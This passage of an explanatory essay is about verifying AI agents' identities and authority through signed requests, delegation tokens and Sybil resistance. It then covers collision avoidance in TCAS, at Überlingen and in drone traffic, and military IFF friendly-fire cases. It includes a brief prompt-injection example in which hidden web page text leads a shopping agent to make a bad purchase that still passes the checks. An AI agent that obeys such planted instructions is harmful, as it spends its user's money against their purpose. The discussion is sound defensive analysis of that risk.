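valid at:   shop.example
expires:    18:30 today
```

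The second line prevents a thief from using a stolen token, because the shop accepts the token only with a request signed by the private key that belongs to K7. If the thief copies the entire signed request and sends it again, the shop sees that its one-time number has already been used and refuses it. But the signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. If Courier's software signed the shop's address but not the delivery address, someone who intercepted the request could redirect the pushchair.

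Giving an agent a password allows it much broader access than a token like Lena's. Amazon complained that Muse could open account pages and order history when a customer prompted it to. Lena's token only lets the agent buy one pushchair. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a gateway outside the agent's control should enforce such limits, and that the token should identify both the particular running agent and the person who authorised it.

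### What the checks leave open

| Successful check | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with access to the private key signed this content | Whether that was the agent or a thief |
| Registration | Courier, or someone controlling its site, published the key | Whether Courier is honest or careful |
| Principal in the token | The account service recorded Lena's approval | Whether she understood it or has since changed her mind |
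| Limits in the token | The action is permitted | Whether it serves Lena's purpose |
| Time and one-time number | The request is not an old one sent again | Whether someone took over the agent a minute ago |

An agent's request can carry a valid signature while the agent is pursuing almost any purpose. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions telling the agent to buy an overpriced pushchair from a dishonest seller on the shop's site. If the agent obeys, its software signs the request as usual and every check passes. The credential still limits the damage, because the agent can't spend more than $300 or buy a second pushchair. In the act, hold or ask rule, a narrow token reduces *H*, the harm from a wrong decision, even if it doesn't make that decision less likely.

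Keeping the secret away from the language model helps against theft but not against this kind of manipulation. Meta says Muse works with stand-ins for passwords, and a separate agent called Sentinel inserts the real ones as a request leaves the virtual machine. If this works as Meta describes, a malicious web page can't get Muse to reveal a password, because Muse never receives it. The page might still cause Muse to use the password for the wrong purchase, which Sentinel or the customer would have to stop.

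If Courier gives fifty instances the same private key, the shop can't tell from a signature which instance made a request, just as it couldn't if they shared an account. Anthropic's guidance on agent security, which The Cipher Brief summarises, recommends giving every instance a unique cryptographic identifier that appears in logs and that an administrator can revoke. Even then, an intruder who copies an instance along with its key can use the copy to impersonate the original until somebody notices.

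A credential also does not show which coalition an agent belongs to. In the migration experiment, the Rust agent would have learned from credentials that the Go agent was a colleague's and not an intruder's, and probably whom to ask about its orders, but the orders would still have conflicted. A token could name a joint project, but then the agents would have to trust whoever keeps the list of members, and a member might still betray the others.

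### One party with many identities

Signatures also can't show that two agents are separate parties. A computer can generate thousands of key pairs in a second, so one person can pose as many agents. If ten honest agents vote on who may use a server, one attacker with eleven invented identities can outvote them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur named this problem after a book about a woman with multiple personalities.

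Douceur examined ways for participants to test one another without a central authority. One is to make each identity prove that it has a resource such as computing power, for example by solving a puzzle that keeps a computer busy. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve, so an attacker with fifty times that participant's computing power can present fifty identities. Everyone must also solve the puzzles at the same time. Otherwise one computer can solve them one after another and present an unlimited number of identities.

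Letting existing members vouch for newcomers is no safer. If a group accepts anyone whom *q* members vouch for, then *q* dishonest members can bring in as many invented identities as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

An authority can make identities scarce by charging for them or by tying each one to a verified person or company. If agents vote and each identity costs *f*, an attacker facing *n* honest voters needs *n* + 1 identities for a majority and pays (*n* + 1)*f*. At $5 per identity, outvoting 1,000 agents costs $5,005. That would deter a prankster but not someone who expects to gain $50,000 from the result.

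Having many identities is often legitimate for AI agents, because a company may need a thousand instances for a large job. The remedy is to count principals instead of agents whenever numbers matter. In Anthropic's queue experiment, a limit per agent would have slowed the flood of requests, but a principal could get around it by starting more agents. A limit per principal prevents this, as long as creating a new principal is expensive.

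Easily replaced identities also weaken punishment, because an agent with a bad record can drop its old key and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when people can change names freely, communities have to distrust newcomers, which is unfair to the honest ones.

### The main proposals

The proposals for agent credentials cover different parts of the process, so most of them could work together.

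Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing the requests that automated agents send to websites. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website, and each request from its agents includes a signature and a pointer to that address. The signature identifies the operator but not the user behind the request. Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard since 2024 that OpenAI already uses to sign its ChatGPT agent's requests.

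**Agent descriptions.** The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Each agent has an *agent card*, a file that lists its provider, its skills and the login methods it accepts. The provider can sign the card, but the protocol doesn't require it. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed.

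**Delegation.** In its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argues that existing methods work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation but become inadequate when agents cross organisational boundaries or pass tasks to other agents. The foundation recommends that agents stop impersonating their users. An agent should instead prove that it acts for a user while remaining distinguishable from that user, as in Lena's token. If it hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on no more permission than it has. These recommendations aren't a standard, though draft extensions to the login standard now exist.

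**Identity inside companies.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026 and took comments until April. The paper, which is not binding, proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to their agents and record what the agents did and on whose authority. Its main examples are agents working within a company, where one administrator can require credentials, so it would not directly settle a dispute between companies like the one between Amazon and Meta.

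**IDs for instances.** *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system behind it. This information could include safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if the instance malfunctions. The paper compares this with aircraft, where an investigator may need records for one particular Boeing 747 as well as for the whole type. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea and also discusses binding agents to people or companies who can be held responsible. These are research proposals, and the 2024 paper considers IDs most warranted where agents can have large effects, such as when they make payments.

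| Proposal | Whom or what it mainly identifies | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator of an automated visitor | Draft standard, in some commercial use |
| Agent2Agent cards | An agent's provider and claimed skills | Published protocol, signature optional |
| OpenID Foundation white paper | The user and the agent, separately | Recommendations |
| NIST concept paper | Agents inside a company | Proposed demonstration project |
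| IDs for AI systems | An instance and the system behind it | Research proposal |

If Muse had signed its requests under Web Bot Auth, Amazon could have verified that Meta ran the agent. A delegation token would also have shown which customer had sent the agent and for what purpose. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that no agreed protocol of this kind had yet been adopted for agents working across companies. That is a fair description of delegation, but signed requests are further along. Amazon and Meta still lack an arrangement that both have accepted, and commercial disagreement may delay one for longer than the cryptography does.

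### Who can require a credential

A credential is useful only if the other side accepts it, and this depends on who has authority over the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Researchers at Gradient Institute prepared the framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. The framework does not commit the government to any action.

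Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can issue all the credentials, require agents to use them and withdraw them after an incident. The server in the migration experiment could have worked this way. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. They can decide together which issuers to trust and what happens to a member whose agent cheats, but no member can impose changes on the rest.

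In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation's own controls cover less at each step, so more depends on shared standards and public infrastructure. They list agent identity standards as one of the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

Muse's visits to Amazon come closest to an open environment. Amazon could set rules for its customers, but Meta had never agreed to them. If the talks succeed, the companies could move to something like federated governance, with an agreed method of identification and agreed consequences for breaking the rules. The deal would cover only those two companies, so a small retailer that Muse visits would benefit only if it could use the same identification method.

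An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that separate solutions will leave companies with a patchwork of identities, each valid on a different platform. It proposes a neutral layer for establishing who stands behind an agent, comparable to the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses for everyone. A domain name shows who controls an address, which is roughly what Web Bot Auth relies on. The comparison is useful, but it makes the proposal look better than it is, because criminals also register domain names.

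### Objections to agent credentials

**Privacy.** If Lena's agent presents the same identifier everywhere, shops, clinics and newspapers can combine their records of what she does. Issuers can prevent this by giving the agent a different pseudonym for each site. A shop can then recognise the agent when it returns, and ban it if necessary, but can't match its records with the clinic's. Allowing only one pseudonym per person at each site also limits Sybil attacks. But an agent banned from one shop has a clean record at the next. The issuer may also be able to link all the pseudonyms, so the scheme reduces the privacy risk but may shift some of it to the issuer.

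**Exclusion of small developers.** A fee or an audit that Meta can easily afford may be too expensive for a student who has written an agent. The simplest form of Web Bot Auth avoids this because anyone with a website can publish a key, but a shop may still admit only names it already knows. A shared standard should at least reduce the technical work. Without one, according to Infosecurity Magazine, developers need a custom arrangement for every platform, which is hardest for those with few staff. Shops could also let unknown agents browse and make small purchases, and ask for stronger evidence before larger ones. A fee high enough to stop Sybil attacks will still exclude some honest people, so it makes sense to charge it only where the number of identities matters.

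**Control by large platforms.** A platform that can reliably identify agents can also shut out its rivals' agents. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that, in the earlier dispute over Comet, critics feared disclosure rules would protect Amazon's own assistant from competition. Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions and accused Amazon of gatekeeping. Amazon replied that delivery and travel services also identify themselves and need the consent of the businesses they deal with. Amazon can also point out that its own agent for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

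Amazon's comparison is a better argument for requiring agents to identify themselves than for excluding them. A shop has good reasons to want to know when software is using a customer's account, since it may have to trace a fraudulent order or stop a malfunctioning agent. Those reasons don't justify refusing every rival agent that identifies itself properly. Refusal would need a separate justification, based on the shop's right to choose its business partners. Whether a very large shop should have that right without limits is a question for competition law.

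Refusing agents that identify themselves also gives developers a reason to disguise them. Let *V* be the value to a developer of getting its agent into the shop, *d* the chance that the shop detects a disguised agent, and *L* the developer's loss if it does. The expected value of disguise is (1 − *d*)*V* − *dL*. If the shop refuses every agent that identifies itself, honesty is worth nothing, so disguise is the better choice whenever *d* is below *V*/(*V* + *L*). If *L* is four times *V*, the shop has to detect more than 20% of disguised agents to make disguise worse than honesty. If it admits half of the agents that identify themselves, honesty is worth 0.5*V*, and the shop has to detect only more than 10%.

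Amazon's terms at the time of the Perplexity case came close to the first situation. According to Cooley, they required agents to identify themselves and confined them to the public parts of the site, so an honest agent could not shop from a customer's account. A developer who wanted its agent to shop there had little to gain from even a cryptographically secure credential.

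## Avoiding collisions among aircraft and drones

Unlike an online shop dealing with an unknown agent, two airliners on a collision course can't pause to check credentials. Their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) keeps them apart without using information about who operates the other aircraft, where it is going or why. It works independently of the controllers on the ground who normally separate aircraft, and is the last safeguard if they make a mistake.

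### How one aircraft climbs and the other descends

TCAS relies on the transponder, a radio device that replies automatically when it receives a certain signal. An encounter between two airliners goes through five steps:

1. TCAS sends a signal about once a second. The delay before the reply shows how far away the other aircraft is, and the reply normally includes its altitude.
2. TCAS divides the distance by the speed at which the aircraft are closing. The result, *tau*, is an estimate of the time left until they are closest. TCAS makes a similar estimate for altitude.
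3. When the time left falls below a first threshold, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*. A voice announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act.
4. Below a second threshold, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, which usually tells the pilots to climb or descend. To choose a direction, TCAS projects both options forward and compares the vertical distance each would leave. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so.
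5. TCAS sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, the message limits the other aircraft to descending.

In most encounters, one TCAS unit detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other receives its message and takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The units then compare addresses. Every modern transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the higher one reverses its choice. Because the addresses always differ, this breaks the kind of symmetry that kept the dining philosophers from eating. Someone could use the address to look up the aircraft's owner, but TCAS works without that information.

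TCAS can even help pilots avoid aircraft with older transponders, whose identity codes it never receives. It can't coordinate maneuvers with those aircraft, so it instructs only the pilots of the aircraft it is installed on.

The thresholds depend on altitude. Above 20,000 feet, the traffic advisory comes when tau falls below 48 seconds and the resolution advisory when it falls below 35. Between about 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, the thresholds are 25 and 15 seconds, because longer warnings would produce too many unnecessary alerts.

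Suppose two jets at the same cruising altitude fly straight at each other, each at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour). They close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute:

| Time left | Distance (nautical miles) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 48 seconds | 12.8 | Traffic advisory |
| 35 seconds | 9.3 | Resolution advisory |
| 30 seconds | 8.0 | Pilots start to climb or descend |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft pass above and below each other |

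TCAS gives its first alert when the other aircraft is just inside its surveillance range, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts at 14 nautical miles. TCAS assumes that pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. Allowing for the time it takes to reach that rate, each aircraft climbs or descends about 700 feet in the remaining half-minute. At most cruising altitudes, TCAS aims for a vertical gap of at least 600 feet, so it is enough for one crew to obey if the other aircraft stays level. If both crews obey, one climbing and the other descending, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. But if both descend at the same rate, they gain no vertical separation.

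Time to collision alone is a poor basis for warnings when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of three minutes, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a distance threshold, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude.

TCAS also avoids the kind of flood that overwhelmed the queue in Anthropic's experiment. Every unit announces its presence every eight to ten seconds and counts the others nearby. As that count rises, each unit transmits less often and at lower power. This is meant to keep TCAS from occupying any transponder more than 2% of the time. It works because every manufacturer has to build the same limits into its equipment.

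### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft carried TCAS, and the two units had correctly agreed that the Tupolev should climb and the Boeing descend. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last minute:

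| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
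| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, about 1,100 feet below their original altitude |

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screens and, for a time, his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

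The Tupolev's crew had started to descend just as TCAS told them to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. Their operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision.

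According to the BFU, the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. TCAS would also have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both instructions were to descend.

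The controller could not have known in time that the Boeing was descending, because his radar display updated only every 12 seconds and did not show the descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then he had turned his attention to another aircraft, because he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend and thought the problem was solved.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules, has since adopted this rule, with an exception for when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. ICAO also forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

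With this rule, the crew doesn't have to decide within seconds which source is right. It also makes sense to put TCAS first because its information is about a second old and it has already issued an instruction to the other aircraft. A controller who doesn't know about the advisory may unintentionally send both aircraft the same way.

The BFU also recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically, because the spoken report at Überlingen came 23 seconds after the advisory and the controller missed it. A TCAS unit can reverse its first advice if the other aircraft moves the wrong way, but at Überlingen the conditions for a reversal were never met while both aircraft descended. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, a page on the aviation reference site SKYbrary, the later version has improved reversal logic that can recognise when two aircraft at nearly the same height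 are both climbing or both descending because one crew has not followed its advisory.

### Filing a drone's flight before take-off

TCAS is of little use to delivery drones, because it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet and these drones usually fly lower. Drone operators instead try to prevent conflicts before take-off through *strategic deconfliction*, in which they share their planned flights and change any that would collide.

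The standards body ASTM sets rules for this exchange in its specification F3548. A company or system called a *service supplier* files each operator's plans. The suppliers find one another's plans through a shared *discovery service*. Suppose a pharmacy wants to fly medicine across a river at 10:00, and another company plans to inspect a bridge there from 9:55 to 10:10.

1. The pharmacy's supplier describes its flight as a series of volumes, each with boundaries on the map, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time.
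2. It asks the discovery service which other plans overlap these volumes, and learns of the bridge inspection.
3. It requests the details from the inspector's supplier, which sends them with a code for the current version of the plan.
4. It changes the pharmacy's flight to avoid the inspection, for example by delaying it until 10:15.
5. It submits the new plan, along with the version codes of all the plans that are still relevant.

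If a required code is missing or out of date, the discovery service rejects the plan, and the supplier has to fetch the latest details and try again. Without this check, the inspector could extend its flight to 10:20 while the pharmacy was still planning around the old end time.

This is the version check on a shared file, applied to other parties' plans. A drone's supplier needs codes only for plans close to its own in space and time, so irrelevant changes don't make the check fail, as they would if it covered a whole repository.

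The pharmacy's supplier must be able to reach the supplier that manages the plan, but it doesn't need to know why the other drone is at the bridge or whether its operator is a competitor. The version codes prove only that the pharmacy's supplier has the latest plans, not that it has read them properly or chosen a safe route.

InterUSS, an open-source project, publishes tests for discovery services. In one, the test software tries to file a plan that overlaps another without giving the other plan's version code. The service passes if it refuses the plan and returns a list of the conflicting plans. *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, from CANSO, an association of air traffic organisations, explains that authorities can use InterUSS's tests to admit service suppliers and monitor them afterwards.

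These tests show whether the software follows the standard, but not how often drones from competing companies come too close in daily service. There is still little public evidence on that from shared operations in 2025 and 2026. Heavy traffic is one reason to want such evidence. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) calls scalability one of the most crucial aspects of drone traffic management. Frequent changes make version checks fail, as they do with a busy status file. If plans near a route changed 30 times a minute, a supplier that needed five seconds between reading them and filing its own would succeed only about 8% of the time.

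Wind may delay the pharmacy's drone, or the bridge inspection may take longer than expected, so the standard includes monitoring of whether flights keep to their plans. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) proposes that drones should also coordinate directly in flight. Each would regularly broadcast where it is, what it intends to do next and how reliable its information is. This would be closer to TCAS, but would give each drone more notice of the other's intentions. It would help only if the other drone had compatible equipment.

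### What remote identification adds

With *remote identification*, a flying drone transmits an identifier and its position by radio or through a network. The identifier works like a number plate. If a drone hovers over a prison, the police can pass its identifier to the authority that keeps the register and find out who is responsible. The prospect of being traced may also deter careless pilots.

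Broadcasting an identification number and current position does much less to keep two drones apart, because neither reveals where a drone will turn next or determines which one has to give way. If the message has no digital signature, a dishonest operator can also send someone else's number, just as an AI agent can send a false user-agent string.

Position reports can still help others with a suitable receiver avoid the drone. Remote identification and strategic deconfliction can also share infrastructure, and CANSO explains that the InterUSS discovery service supports both. But a drone may have a correct identification number without having filed a plan, or may drift outside the plan it had approved.

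### Right of way without identities

Neither TCAS nor the discovery service can detect an aircraft that transmits nothing and files no plan. Pilots have long avoided such aircraft by looking out of the window and following right-of-way rules, which assign duties based on the aircraft's relative positions and directions of travel.

Under ICAO's rules, when two aircraft converge at about the same altitude, the one that has the other on its right gives way, and the other keeps its heading and speed. When their paths cross, exactly one aircraft has the other on its right, so the pilots can work out which should give way without communicating. If the aircraft meet head-on, both turn right, so they move apart and pass safely. In DPBench, by contrast, the agents reached deadlock when they all took the fork on their right.

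Right-of-way rules can fail when more than two aircraft meet. If three approach the same point from evenly spaced directions, each has one of the others on its right, so all three have to give way and none can rely on another to hold its course. TCAS tries to find a single manoeuvre that avoids every threat, but it can't always achieve full separation from all of them.

Everyone also has to use the same rule. In Russia at the time of the Überlingen collision, a pilot who saw an aircraft on the left had to descend, and one who saw an aircraft on the right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the Russian rule would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of what TCAS advised. The BFU does not list this difference among the causes of the collision, but it shows how pilots following different rules can endanger each other even when each rule is sensible.

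The geometry helps only if at least the pilot who must give way sees the other aircraft. The BFU concluded that darkness and a closing speed of more than 700 knots made it impossible for the pilots to avoid the Überlingen collision by sight. A drone has no pilot on board, so it needs sensors such as cameras, radar or microphones to detect an aircraft that is not transmitting. If a small aeroplane at 100 knots and a drone at 40 knots fly straight towards each other, they close at about 72 metres a second. If the drone needs 20 seconds to detect the aeroplane, choose a manoeuvre and get clear, its sensors need a range of at least 1.4 kilometres. They must also cover every direction from which an aeroplane could approach.

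### The American rule on silent aircraft

The United States is deciding who should give way when a drone meets an aircraft that doesn't transmit its position. Drone operators now need individual exemptions for most commercial flights *beyond visual line of sight*, where the drone is too far away for its pilot to see. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule that would largely replace these exemptions.

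Under the proposal, drones would have the right of way over aircraft with people on board, with four exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists them. The drone would have to yield if the other aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B, a system that sends out satellite-based position reports, or an approved alternative;
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports;
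- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over one of the most densely populated areas.

Under the first exception, the duty to yield depends on whether an aircraft transmits its position. Under the other three, it depends on where the aircraft is. None depends on who owns the aircraft. A drone can receive a position broadcast and move away, so it makes sense for it to yield to an aircraft that sends one. The rule also gives pilots of older aircraft a reason to buy a transmitter.

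The rule works less well if the other aircraft isn't broadcasting its position. Its pilot would have to yield to a drone that may be too small to see in time, and the drone might not detect the aircraft either. The rule could then be used to assign fault after a collision, but it wouldn't prevent one. Crowell & Moring report that many commenters expected confusion from rules that change between areas, and that some had practical concerns about making aircraft with people on board yield to drones.

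More than half of the first-round comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA therefore asked for further comments in January and February 2026, including on portable transmitters for pilots. It missed the 1 February deadline set by a presidential order. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, an official at the transport department said the department took more time to avoid tying the rule to technology that might soon be out of date. He also said the final rule would closely resemble the public proposal.

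The final rule had still not appeared in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and other aircraft.

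### False positions and too little room

TCAS is hard to mislead about distance because it measures distance itself. Some units reduce radio traffic by listening to the positions that other aircraft broadcast. They check these positions with their own signal once a minute when the other aircraft is far from being a threat, and every ten seconds when it is close in either distance or altitude. When it is close in both, they stop relying on broadcasts and measure the other aircraft's position every second. The units thus put more effort into verification when a false report could do more harm, which is consistent with the act, hold or ask rule.

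TCAS is weaker on altitude, because it relies on the figure in the other aircraft's reply. If an aircraft is 300 feet above an airliner but a faulty instrument reports it as 300 feet below, TCAS may direct the airliner's pilots to climb towards it. If the reply contains no altitude, TCAS can warn of traffic but can't recommend a climb or descent.

A drone that relies only on broadcasts is easier to fool. If an aeroplane transmits a position half a mile from its true one, the drone may leave empty airspace and fly into the aeroplane's path. A prankster could also broadcast positions for aircraft that don't exist and force drones to keep giving way. Radar or a camera on the drone could expose either problem, because it doesn't depend on what other aircraft transmit. The discovery service can't, because it compares versions of plans and doesn't measure the drones' actual positions.

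Knowing other aircraft's positions accurately helps little if there is no room to avoid them. TCAS doesn't tell pilots to descend when they are below about 1,100 feet, and on some aircraft it can't recommend a climb near their maximum altitude. Drones between tall buildings or in a crowded delivery corridor may have even fewer options. Strategic deconfliction is therefore most valuable where last-minute manoeuvres would be hardest, provided somebody limits flights to the number the space can hold.

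These methods don't require knowing whose side an aircraft is on, because nearly everyone in the air wants to avoid a collision. Air-defence crews can't assume that of an unidentified aircraft, so they also have to judge whether it is hostile.

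## Friendly aircraft shot down by mistake

Air-defence crews recognise their own side's aircraft mainly through *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A ship, ground station or aircraft sends a coded radio signal, the challenge, and a transponder on the other aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of an inquiry into one of the cases below, lists five modes of IFF. All coalition aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy without the secret key can't produce the right reply.

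A correct encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, so IFF can only confirm friends. The transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or the equipment that sent the challenge may be faulty. Civilian airliners can't answer an encrypted challenge either.

### How many silent aircraft are hostile

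Suppose 200 friendly and 2 hostile aircraft are in the air. If 2% of the friends fail to reply and no enemy replies, a crew gets no answer from 4 friends and 2 enemies. A crew that fired at all six would hit two friends for every enemy, because friends are 100 times as common as enemies and an enemy is only 50 times as likely to be silent.

The result also depends on the crew's own equipment. If a fault in it makes half of the friends appear silent, there are 100 silent friends and 2 silent enemies, and the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile falls to 2%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still think the chance is one in three.

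Repeating the challenge adds little evidence, because a transponder without power cannot reply. The crew needs evidence that does not depend on the same equipment, such as a radio call, a list of expected flights or the aircraft's next turn.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the operators' screen showed it coming straight at them.

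The computer based this classification on the object's flight profile and lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during its mission. The crew could not use the procedure for returning without IFF because they did not know about the fault. The missile battery had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor,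 although a transponder without power would probably not have answered in that mode either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, wrote that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board considered that a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

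**The decision to fire.** The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting can therefore provide information even when nobody answers. But the crew broke no rule by firing, because their rules of engagement allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the battery challenged the aircraft again before firing, but repeating the challenge could not reveal that the transponder was dead.

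The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The RAF commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should exchange a challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should respond to every type of IFF failure. With either measure, the Tornado's crew could have learned that their IFF had failed and used the procedure for a failed transponder.

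### Four thousand friends for every enemy

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined both shoot-downs. The task force's wording implies that Patriot had classified the Navy jet as an attacking ballistic missile. The full report is secret, and the public summary does not reconstruct the Patriot crew's decision. The summary identifies three general shortfalls behind the incidents, but the task force cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

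The first shortfall was the identity signal, Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The shared picture was also poor. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the links needed to exchange and match their tracks, though people tended to assume they did so. As a result, a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield.

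Finally, the decision to fire was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The task force rounds this to 4,000 friends for every enemy. At that ratio, if 2% of friends failed to reply, there would be 80 silent friends for each enemy, and only about 1% of silent objects would be hostile. A battery can also use an object's speed and path to help identify it. But some 60 batteries were watching these flights, and the task force estimated the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

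The task force recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the shared picture, reserving safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over major actions. More control would require new software, displays and training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training mattered because Patriot officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

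### Two missiles from USS Gettysburg

Human control did not prevent a similar error two decades later. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy published a redacted investigation in December 2025.

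The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift took over in the room where the crew tracks aircraft while the jets were returning, and its members did not know the system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. A Navy officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said the underlying software problem affected other ships too.

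According to Station HYPO's commentary *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, the ship's missile system automatically challenges a target before firing and will not shoot if the target replies correctly in Mode 5, an encrypted IFF mode. If so, the last safeguard depended on the same unreliable signal. To work during an IFF fault, a safeguard has to treat a possible fault in the ship's own equipment differently from a missing reply.

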